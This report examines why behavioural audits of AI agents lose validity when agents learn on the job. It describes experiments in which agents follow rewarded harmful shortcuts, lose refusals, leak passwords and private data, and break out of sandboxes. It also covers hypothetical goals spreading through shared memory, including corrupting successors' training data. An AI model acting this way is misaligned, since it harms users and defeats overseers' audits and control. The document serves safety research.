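# Why pre-deployment behavioural audits become harder and more costly for agents that learn on the job

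## What does a pre-deployment behavioural audit test, and what does it take for granted?

A behavioural audit tests what an AI agent does across many scenarios, to find harmful or unintended conduct. An agent here is a language model together with the software that lets it run code, read files, send messages and call other programs. Developers audit an agent before they release it, and they assume the results describe the agent that people will use. Audits measure what researchers call propensities, which are what the agent tends to do when it has the opportunity to deceive, flatter or exceed its permissions. They differ from capability tests, which measure what a system can do, such as whether it can find a security hole in a program.

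Most language models are deployed with fixed weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), and auditing practice developed around that fact. But an agent that learns on the job keeps changing during deployment as a result of its experience. It may store notes and read them later, or its weights may continue to change. After some months, it is no longer quite the agent that the auditors examined. How much this matters depends on how the audit produces its result and how the agent changes.

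### How an audit works

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes auditing a model by hand as building test environments, running the model in them, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool, automates much of this work. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and added 70 scenarios in January 2026 with *Petri 2.0*. With the third version, Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, so that the tool would be independent of any AI laboratory. By May 2026, Meridian Labs' change log listed version 3.0.9.

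Petri uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays everyone and everything the target encounters, and the judge reads the finished transcript. The auditor starts from a seed, a short written description of a situation worth testing. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the tool has more than 170 built-in seeds. One tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) toward a user in a manic episode. The auditor uses the seed to invent a user and write a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), then converses with the target for up to 30 turns.

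The auditor can also define tools that do not exist, such as an email program, and make up the results when the target calls them, including the emails it finds in the mailbox. When the target refuses or objects, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. It can also write the first words of the target's reply, a technique known as prefilling, but according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, Petri leaves this off by default because many model providers restrict it.

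After the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript. Petri has 38 built-in scoring dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy, concerning conduct, admirable conduct and signs that the target recognised it was being tested. The judge gives each dimension a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification that cites particular messages, so a human can check its work. On most dimensions, a higher score is worse.

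The last step is to combine the scores into a figure the developer can report, usually an average or a rate, and compare it with the figure for earlier models. Missing scores can distort this figure. Since version 3.0.6, when a judge model refuses to score a transcript, Petri keeps the transcript and records an empty score. If the judge refuses most often on the worst transcripts, the average will make the model's conduct look better than it was.

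Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from the rest of a computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, and that in most of them escape was the only way to complete the task. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. These rates are useful for comparing the models, but the 3.1 percent is not a forecast of how often Mythos 5.2 will break out of a sandbox at a customer's office, because the designers chose the scenarios to tempt it.

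### What a current audit covers

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is larger than a default Petri run. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method for an earlier model, reports 2,300 sessions, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, scored on roughly 30 dimensions.

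Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and refers to thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks, and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are useful because an agent that cannot succeed honestly has a reason to cheat or falsely claim success. Opus 5.5 scored better on the audit than any other model Anthropic had tested, and the company reports that the model is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also says that the testing still has limits.

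The audit is one part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which also reports on biological and chemical risks, the model's ability to do AI research, its cyberattack skills, harmful requests in conversation, and its conduct as an agent in coding and computer-use settings. Anthropic concludes from this evidence that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. Outside evaluators also tested the model, including METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. The card therefore gives a fairly detailed picture of one system in September 2026.

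Much recent work on audits aims to make the simulated scenes resemble deployment conditions, meaning the tasks, users, tools, permissions and accumulated state that an agent has in real use. Petri can filter out auditor messages that look artificial, and it can audit a target that runs inside custom software with sub-agents. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the real system prompt and scaffold, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks. This realism is meant to address evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The newest Claude models voice that suspicion more often than their recent predecessors. In its announcement of Dish, Anthropic mentions only the prompt and the scaffold, not the notes, files and habits that an agent would have after half a year in one company.

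### The frozen-system assumption

Suppose an audit finds that a model misleads its user in one scenario out of a hundred. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) identifies the assumption needed to apply that figure to a customer in another country eight months later. For a given input, every copy of the released system must produce the same probability distribution of outputs, across users and over time. The outputs themselves may differ, since a language model samples its words at random, but their probabilities must remain the same as on the day of the test.

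Developers save a great deal of work by assuming that a model's behaviour does not depend on time or on the user, because one audit per release is then enough for every customer. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the resulting life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A government institute can test a model and write a useful report because the same model ships. Developers do update their models, but as separate versions, each of which can have its own audit.

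Safeguards used after release depend on the same assumption. Developers filter a model's inputs and outputs, and some monitor its written reasoning for warning signs. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, developers calibrate these monitors on pre-release evaluations. If the agent's reasoning later changes, a monitor may flag inputs the agent has learned to handle correctly, or miss a kind of failure that did not exist during calibration.

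The assumption is only approximately true even for systems that do not learn on the job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has stricter safeguards, and when these block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead. The same request can therefore produce quite different behaviour in the two products. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic tested agentic behaviour without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The tested version can also differ from the released one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR worked with an early version that was better at AI research.

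These discrepancies are manageable because somebody made each change deliberately and can describe it. An evaluator who knows that the production filters were off during a test can allow for that. An agent that learns on the job changes in ways that nobody chose individually and that differ from customer to customer.

The frozen-system assumption only lets auditors apply an audit result, good or bad, to later times and other users. It does not guarantee that the scenarios were realistic, that the judge scored well, or that the target behaved naturally under test.

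### Three kinds of learning on the job

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify learning after release by what changes.

The first possibility is the context, the text a model can see during a single session. Earlier turns of a conversation affect later answers, but only until the session ends. Every major chat application works this way, as do agent frameworks. This time limit makes context the weakest form of learning on the job, although sessions have become longer as context windows have grown.

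In the second kind, the agent writes to an external store and reads from it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. A store whose entries accumulate across tasks is called a memory bank. Commercial examples as of May 2026 include ChatGPT's memory across conversations, Anthropic's memory feature for teams using Claude at work, and agent skills, which are saved instructions that an agent can load when a task needs them. In a simpler version for coding agents, several Claude Code sub-agents working on one task can share a text file named CLAUDE.md, whose contents influence all of them.

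The remaining kind changes the system's parameters in response to experience. These are usually its weights, although Pacchiardi and colleagues also include agents that modify their architecture. Updating weights during deployment was still a research subject in May 2026. In January, Barez judged that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale and probably would not for some time. Neither source establishes what a developer may run internally.

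Barez defines continual learning more narrowly than Pacchiardi and colleagues do. He excludes memory and document retrieval, because the model is only looking something up and an operator who finds a harmful document can delete it. The distinction affects how easily anyone can repair a bad lesson. But the wider definition is more useful to an auditor, because a changed text file can make the agent respond to a user's instruction differently than it did in the audit, just as changed weights can. Both definitions exclude new versions that a developer deliberately trains and releases.

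Learning can also be individual or central. If each customer's agent keeps its own memory, both parts of the frozen-system assumption fail, because behaviour depends on the user as well as the date. If a developer instead pools experience into one shared model, all customers still use the same system at any given moment, and only the assumption that the system stays the same over time fails. Central learning is therefore easier to audit, but anything harmful the model learns can affect every customer.

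### State, in notation

Pacchiardi and colleagues express all of this with a single symbol. Let z be the internal state of the agent: everything carried forward that affects later behaviour, including earlier inputs and outputs, stored memories, files and weights. The state has two indices, one for the session and one for the turn within it. After each turn an update mechanism produces the next state from the input that the agent received, the output that it gave and the feedback that came back from its environment. When a new input x arrives, the agent draws its output from the distribution

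p(· | z, x).

The dot stands for any output the system can produce. For a frozen system, z keeps its release value, z₀, in every session and turn, so the distribution depends on x alone. For a learning system, the same x can have different consequences on different days. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to merge a change into the company's main codebase. In its first week, the agent runs the full test suite before it merges. When it receives the same request, word for word, in its sixth month, z has changed because the agent's memory bank now contains forty notes recording that this team was in a hurry and approved merges without tests.

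The notation also makes it possible to separate two sources of error in an audit. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not write out the following step, but it needs only simple algebra. Let R(z, D) be the rate of bad conduct when an agent begins in state z and meets scenarios drawn from a collection D. Write A for the audit's scenarios and U for the situations that arise in real use. The audit measures R(z₀, A), while the customer is exposed to R(z, U). The gap between them is

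R(z, U) − R(z₀, A) = [R(z, U) − R(z₀, U)] + [R(z₀, U) − R(z₀, A)].

The first bracket is drift, the change in behaviour since the release audit. It is zero for a frozen system, but for a learning system it may be large or small, positive or negative, and the release audit contains no direct information about it. The second bracket is the effect of unrealistic test scenarios, which is a problem for every model. Better scenarios reduce only the second bracket. The two also interact over time, because an agent's outputs influence what its users ask next and therefore what it learns from.

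A Petri audit does go slightly beyond z₀. Its conversations run for up to 30 turns, so the judge sees the effects of accumulated context. Each new conversation starts afresh unless the auditor writes an invented history into the scene.

Nobody can test z itself, because it is enormous and its form varies between systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose summarising it as a behavioural profile of capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe a person by traits rather than a complete life history. The profile excludes particular facts the agent has retained, such as a password or a customer's billing record, and the agent's tools and permissions. This separation is sensible because an agent whose profile has not changed can still do more damage once it has a password in its memory.

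### Bounded and legible updates

Some kinds of learning undermine an audit more than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", draws two distinctions that matter for how much of an audit remains valid after the agent learns.

An update is bounded if it can move the agent only a limited distance from the version the auditors tested, and unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from that version over time. An update is legible if people can read what the agent has learned, as when it stores plain text, and opaque otherwise. Weight changes are mostly opaque with present methods, although, according to the post, researchers might learn to interpret some of them. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

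Either property can exist without the other. A page of notes with a strict length limit is legible and probably bounded. A small add-on to the weights, with a cap on how much it may change, would be bounded in one sense but still opaque. If a text archive grows without limit, each entry is legible, but no person will read them all, and their combined effect on behaviour may be hard to foresee.

Because a text memory is legible, an overseer can search it for troubling conclusions, block an entry before the agent stores it, or delete all the memories and return to the agent that passed the audit. Changes to weights can't be undone as easily unless the developer has kept an earlier copy and is willing to lose everything the agent has learned since. But an overseer can read a note without knowing what the agent will do with it. The forty notes about hurried merges, for example, might all be accurate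 and look harmless to a reviewer.

Boundedness is harder to define, because someone has to decide how to measure the distance between a deployed model and the version that was evaluated. Barez suggests that regulators could require the model to stay within a measurable distance of its evaluated state and be evaluated again if it strays too far, but he acknowledges that no such scheme is fully developed. A limit on the size of a memory file or on the change in weights is easy to enforce, but the auditor needs a limit on the change in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that the first kind of limit may not provide the second. In some dynamical systems, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences later. Whether learning agents behave like this is an open empirical question, so for now a cap on the size of updates is at best indirect evidence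 that behavioural drift is limited.

### The auditor's three options

In principle, a developer could audit the agent again after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and separately for each user. Chan similarly argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. The 2026 sequence leaves the auditor with three options.

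One approach is to simulate the memory. Before release, the auditor gives the agent a synthetic memory bank made to resemble what deployment would produce, then runs the scenarios. In the notation above, the auditor replaces z₀ with an artificial state and hopes that it is close to the states customers will encounter. According to the paper, a bank of realistic size may be possible, but it probably wouldn't contain the chains of cause and effect that form over months of actual work. Even if it sufficed, it would probably make audits more expensive.

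A developer can also wait for real memories to form. At regular intervals during deployment, it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's current state, and runs a behavioural audit on the copy. This measures behaviour in a state the agent has actually reached, so nobody has to guess what memories months of work would leave. One objection is that repeated audits would require a large amount of resources. The audit also comes late, because the agent has already been working in that state before anyone examines it.

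The third option is to audit the agent without simulating deployment conditions and hope that the results carry over. This is the cheapest option and the closest to existing practice. Developers who choose it in effect assume that drift is small without measuring it. The authors expect that these developers could not rely on behavioural audits as much as they do today, but are cautiously optimistic that the approach will be good enough for agents that learn through text and within sufficiently tight bounds. They base this optimism on first principles, and the post offers no experiment to support it.

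## How can an agent that passed its audit come to behave differently on the job?

If an agent hardly changes after release, the cheapest of the auditor's options may be good enough. But researchers have begun to propose ways it could change, and have tested some of them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists three ways in which an agent's goals could shift. Its work may reward bad conduct, it may reflect on its goals and keep the conclusions, or goals may pass from one copy of the agent to another through shared memory. Experimenters have also found that an agent can become less careful as its memory fills with individually harmless records.

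The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others. Several groups have measured changes in behaviour caused by rewarded shortcuts and by accumulated records, though only in laboratories and often on tests chosen to provoke failure. The idea that persistent reflection changes behaviour is still a conjecture, and the public examples of goals spreading between agents could have other explanations.

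### Work that rewards bad conduct

Before release, a developer can choose what a model learns from, removing training exercises that reward cheating and adding material meant to keep the model honest. After release, an agent learns from whatever job its customer gives it, and nobody has chosen that job for its effect on the agent's conduct. The post on continual learning compares this with human careers. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulating others. On this view, learning on the job is another round of training whose objective is success at the job.

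An agent also has to choose which lessons to keep, and it will usually keep those that seemed to work. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that success in one place shows that a lesson is useful, not that the agent may apply it more widely. If the agent keeps the successes and drops the counterexamples, it will carry habits into situations where they are no longer safe. Chen and colleagues describe this as a possible mechanism of drift, not an established one.

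Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether models follow shortcuts that their memories show were rewarded. They wrote 40 cases by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. They put the history into the model's prompt in the format of AgentNet, a system that stores an agent's past successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones. A language model and a human judged whether each answer was safe.

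Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With them, in more than 60 percent of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good feedback. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how readily a model follows a bad precedent but not how often one would arise in ordinary work.

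A longer simulation suggests how such a precedent could arise. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 rounds with simulated users and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings. An audit at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. But the study tested only one model, with ten requests each time, so the exact timing and size of the decline deserve little weight.

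Agents that learn by changing their weights can instead become less safe gradually, without any single incident causing the change. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of a small Qwen model this way for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell over the course of training, although the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below where it had started. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained on its own failures, but did neither afterwards.

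All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 40 cases on 11 newer models. The two teams share members, so this is not an independent check. When the histories were added, the unsafe rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0 to 100 percent in customer service and from 0 to 50 percent in medicine. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 0 to 100 percent in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without the histories.

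Claude's perfect score is the most informative result, because it shows that a model can read a record of rewarded misconduct without copying it. The other numbers are rough. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that each field had ten cases, so a single answer would move a rate by ten points. In sales, the other ten models also gave unsafe answers in 40 to 80 percent of cases before they had any history, whereas Shao and colleagues had found none.

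Telling the agent to be careful with its memories helps only partly. When Shao and colleagues instructed models to treat their memories as references and make their own decisions, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Liu and colleagues tested a similar instruction on newer models. It eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but left its unsafe rate in customer service at 100 percent. Two other models behaved worse in sales with the instruction than without it.

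There is also some evidence that bad incentives can change weights. Liu and colleagues trained models on the responses that simulated, biased users preferred, and the models became less honest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on Olmo models that learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In some runs the misconduct spread beyond cheating, but not consistently. These results make it more credible that bad incentives could change agents that update their weights on the job, but both experiments took place in training that researchers controlled and did not measure the effect in agents at work.

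### Reflection that the agent keeps

An agent with a memory bank can write down a conclusion about its own goals and act on it a month later, and if several copies share the bank, the others can read it too. The post on continual learning focuses mainly on what Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI safety, calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. Ngo's human example is a utilitarian who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare. Such a change can lead someone to extend moral concern to animals, or to endorse something monstrous because it follows from a simple principle.

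An agent might think about its goals on the job because they conflict. An agent that is supposed to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it cannot be both, and it may respond by ranking one above the other. Developers may also ask for reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them. Unfamiliar situations, in which nobody has said what people would want, could also lead an agent to think about its goals.

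The post acknowledges that other researchers disagree, and that they can reply that planning how to achieve a goal does not require asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers can build agents that do not question their instructions. The post answers that planning often involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will have the habit of questioning goals in some form. It is less obvious whether the agent would question its most basic instructions, and no experiment in the post settles this.

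The closest thing to a direct observation of this change comes from agents that rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and keeps a file called SOUL describing how it should behave. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and recorded what they changed. MiniMax-M2.1, which the researchers ranked strongest of the four models, actively revised its SOUL file, while the weaker models read posts but left theirs alone. Agents whose files strongly emphasised safety at the start mostly kept them unchanged.

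The revisions did not make the agents less safe on the one test the researchers ran. They gave four models the file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten and exposed them to 30 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages to hijack an agent. The attacks succeeded less often on every model. For Qwen3-32B the rate dropped from 53 to 33 percent, but for two of the others only one fewer attack out of 30 succeeded. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because about a third of the most popular posts on Moltbook were about safety, which would not be true everywhere. So agents do turn what they read into lasting instructions about themselves, and whether this makes them more or less safe probably depends on what they read. Resistance to hijacking is also a narrow measure, and is weak evidence of whether an agent's goals have changed.

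### Goals that spread through shared memory

Alex Mallen gives the most developed argument that dangerous goals in particular would spread after release, in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025). If copies of an agent share a long-term memory, one copy might, in some unusual context, adopt a long-term goal that it can only achieve by gaining influence. That copy would then have a reason to pass the goal on to later copies, since they could work toward it too. A copy that only aims to finish today's spreadsheet has no such reason. Shared memory would therefore tend to preserve influence-seeking goals more than others, and Mallen thinks many influence-seeking goals are dangerous.

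His example is an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that humans cannot read, so that future copies will care more about the subject. As these notes accumulate, a passing complaint could grow into a settled goal, strong enough to motivate the AI to corrupt its successors' training data. A release audit could miss this because the complaint was rare or absent when the auditors looked.

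Mallen described the risk as speculative. In 2025 he knew of no clear concrete example, and it was uncertain what kind of memory such goals would spread through. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expects the selection of text memories to be weaker and more benign than the strong pressure of reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that if reinforcement learning did not produce power-seeking goals in training, the selection of memories probably won't produce them at work. This argument is weaker, the commenter adds, if a developer worked hard to suppress such goals in training and did nothing comparable afterwards.

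Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) describes how an AI could pass its audits and turn hostile only after release. An AI that is already hostile when training ends has to hide this through most of its training and every audit, which takes considerable skill, while one that turns hostile after release has nothing to hide until then. It might, for instance, consider seizing more computing power only when it has a large real task and the means to do so, a situation that no audit reproduced. Redwood Research therefore considers spread after release the most likely near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile, though still quite unlikely with current systems, which are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company risk reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed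 the possibility, and Anthropic relied largely on the same limits in the model's abilities.

Redwood Research's real-world example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *No, Grok, No* that xAI upgraded Grok over the July 4 weekend of 2025, and that its conduct, already bad, then got worse. For a while it often called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research interprets this as a trait that first appeared by accident and then spread from post to post, because Grok can read posts on X.

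xAI explained the episode differently. Its engineers experimented with Grok's instructions to find which lines were responsible, and Willison (2025), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces what they reported. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply, and a third to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging.

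These two explanations are compatible up to a point. An instruction to reflect the tone of other posts could let one offensive exchange encourage the next. But every copy of Grok received the same instructions, and a shared cause would produce many similar posts even if no copy influenced another. To show that the behaviour spread between copies, someone would have to compare copies that had seen the earlier posts with copies that had not. The episode supports the modest claim that a deployed system's public character can change within days. It lends little support to Mallen's argument, because nothing in these accounts suggests that Grok had a long-term goal, stored it in memory, or tried to pass it on. The developer also made the change that triggered the episode and could have audited it.

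The post on continual learning has an example closer to Mallen's idea, in which the content promotes its own copying. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopt in long conversations. Chatbots with these personas persuade users to start more chats with them, share prompts that bring the character back, and post descriptions of it online. People do the copying, though, and their enthusiasm may explain much of the spread. Agents that share a memory bank could pass such content to each other without human help.

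*towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes an ongoing laboratory test of one step in this process, which places a model in a situation where misconduct has already begun and checks whether the model continues it. Preliminary results and a similar UK AI Security Institute test on research sabotage indicate that leading models sometimes do. If so, a misbehaving copy that leaves its unfinished work in a shared folder could affect other copies that are not themselves inclined to misbehave. Nobody has yet shown the effect passing through a long chain of copies, which Mallen's argument requires.

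### Harmless records that pile up

An agent's conduct can also change without a bad incentive, a new goal or an attacker. Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, imagines a coding assistant that passes its audit and then has legitimate conversations with security researchers for six months. It learns enough about breaking into software that the original assessment of its abilities is no longer accurate. Several experiments have tested similar cases.

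Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B a set of ordinary bug-fixing tasks. Over three rounds, the agent distilled strategies from its earlier attempts. They then asked it to write harmful code, with the strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 percent before the three rounds to 54.4 percent afterwards, although its weights never changed. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose by less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. With a reminder that the strategies were only for reference, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent.

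In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a separate group, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), found the same direction of change in a broader experiment. They let agents based on seven models build up memories from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks. With a fixed memory, the rate rose for every model on all three collections of harmful tasks, 21 comparisons in total. When the memory kept growing and the researchers tested the household agents every 20 steps, the rate climbed early and stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

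Memory makes a prompt longer, and long prompts can degrade a model's performance regardless of what they contain. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by removing the memories and lengthening the agent's general instructions by the same amount. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that agents carried out in each condition.

| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memory |
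|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is because a record of a completed task describes how to act but never when to refuse. The agents became even less safe when they retrieved more of these records at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every rewarded shortcut in Liu and colleagues' 40 cases, also became somewhat less safe in these tests. Apparently, even a model that recognises bad precedents can become more inclined to act after reading many good ones.

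Part of the increase comes from improved ability. When the researchers read the cases in which memory turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one, they found that in some of them memory had only helped the agent format its commands correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had failed before. This explained between 18 and 39 percent of such cases in the household setting, depending on the model, and fewer on the browser tasks. The added ability still makes the agent more dangerous, but its willingness to do harm may not have changed in these cases.

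Real agents would also receive some harmful requests, and they might remember refusing them. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the stream and controlled what the agent remembered. Memories of refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful conduct, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. When it remembered only the harmful tasks it had carried out, its conduct kept getting worse.

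### Separating memory from the passage of time

An agent can commit more misconduct in its sixth month than in its first because the situations it meets have changed, even if its memory is not to blame. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An email assistant worked through one mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, containing 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. Its violations, such as leaking private information, increased over the months, but so did those of an assistant without any memory. Enron was heading for collapse in that period, the volume of email was surging, and the subjects were becoming more sensitive. In the earlier notation, both the agent's state z and the situations it met were changing, and counting violations over time cannot separate their effects.

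The researchers held the situations fixed by giving the agent the same test inputs, or probes, at every stage. They reset the agent, replayed the first ℓ interactions from a stream of work to fill its memory, and saved a snapshot. They then ran the probes on the snapshot, which was read-only so that the agent could not store the probes and carry them into later tests. They repeated this with larger values of ℓ. Any change in the answers had to come from the memory or from chance.

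Each probe also went to a memoryless copy of the agent with the same settings. The researchers counted a violation as memory-induced only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the memoryless copy did not, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. For a memory design a and a probe x, let m_a(x, ℓ) be 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With n probes, the memory-induced violation rate after ℓ interactions is

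q_a(ℓ) = (1/n) · Σ m_a(x, ℓ),

where the sum runs over the n probes. With 40 probes, a rate of 0.3 means that memory caused a violation on 12 of them. The definition is fairly strict, since it leaves out any probe on which both copies failed. A language model decided which answers were unsafe, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 91 percent of 855 test pairs. That leaves enough error to blur small differences between designs.

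Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. Some designs keep everything, some keep only the latest exchanges, and others write summaries, forget old material, or arrange it in a tree. The researchers took a snapshot and ran 40 probes every 200 interactions.

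For most designs, the rate rose as the memory grew. In the worst of them, it reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the two invented streams. With a short-term memory, which favours recent exchanges, the rate stayed roughly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were similar.

Two features were associated with a steep rise. One was retrieval that searches the agent's whole history for anything similar to the current request. In a medical practice with several diabetic patients, such a search can bring up one patient's treatment when another asks about medication. The other was summarising. In one case, the memory held two authorised emails about severance, one promising £15,000 to an employee and the other £25,000 to a colleague. The agent summarised these as a range for European staff, and when a third employee asked what to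 expect, it promised £20,000. Both emails were accurate and the summary was reasonable, but the promise had no basis in either.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested whether the order of events mattered, or only their content, by shuffling the stream before filling the memory, first in blocks of 50 interactions and then completely. The upward trend largely persisted after the block shuffle. After a complete shuffle, several designs still became riskier as they accumulated more content, although the tree-shaped memory had a much lower rate than before. The researchers conclude that accumulated content is the main cause and that order has a secondary effect that depends on the design.

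This result is compatible with the refund agent's conduct collapsing after one particular incident, because the two experiments measured different things. An agent can leak a patient's record as long as the record is in memory, whatever came before it. The refund agent chose its own actions, received ratings for them, and then acted on what it had learned, so earlier events affected later ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues fixed their streams in advance, so shuffling them cannot show how much depends on such feedback.

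The rates of 0.3 to 0.5 come from probes that the researchers chose from harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot. A random sample of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The selected probes are therefore useful for comparing designs and detecting a trend, but not for estimating how often a deployed assistant would cause harm.

### Agents with access to files and passwords

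Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw-type agents, which keep their memories in plain text files and can use the files, commands and passwords on a user's machine. They wrote 20 probes based on realistic programming tasks. In one, a user asks for a script that checks whether a service is working, and the agent saves a note on how to run it. When the user later asks for the check, the agent follows its note and exposes a password.

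The researchers kept the note the same in every condition and varied the amount of unrelated, harmless material around it, from nothing to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of routine exchanges with developers. They gave each password a unique value and searched for it in the agent's replies, the files it wrote and the record of its tool calls. No judge had to interpret the result, and an agent that kept the password out of its reply but left it in a log would still fail.

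They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. The violation rate increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform they ran. Haiku's rose most steeply and Opus's least. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 0.10 (two probes) on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 (six probes) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out in any run that what it was doing was unsafe.

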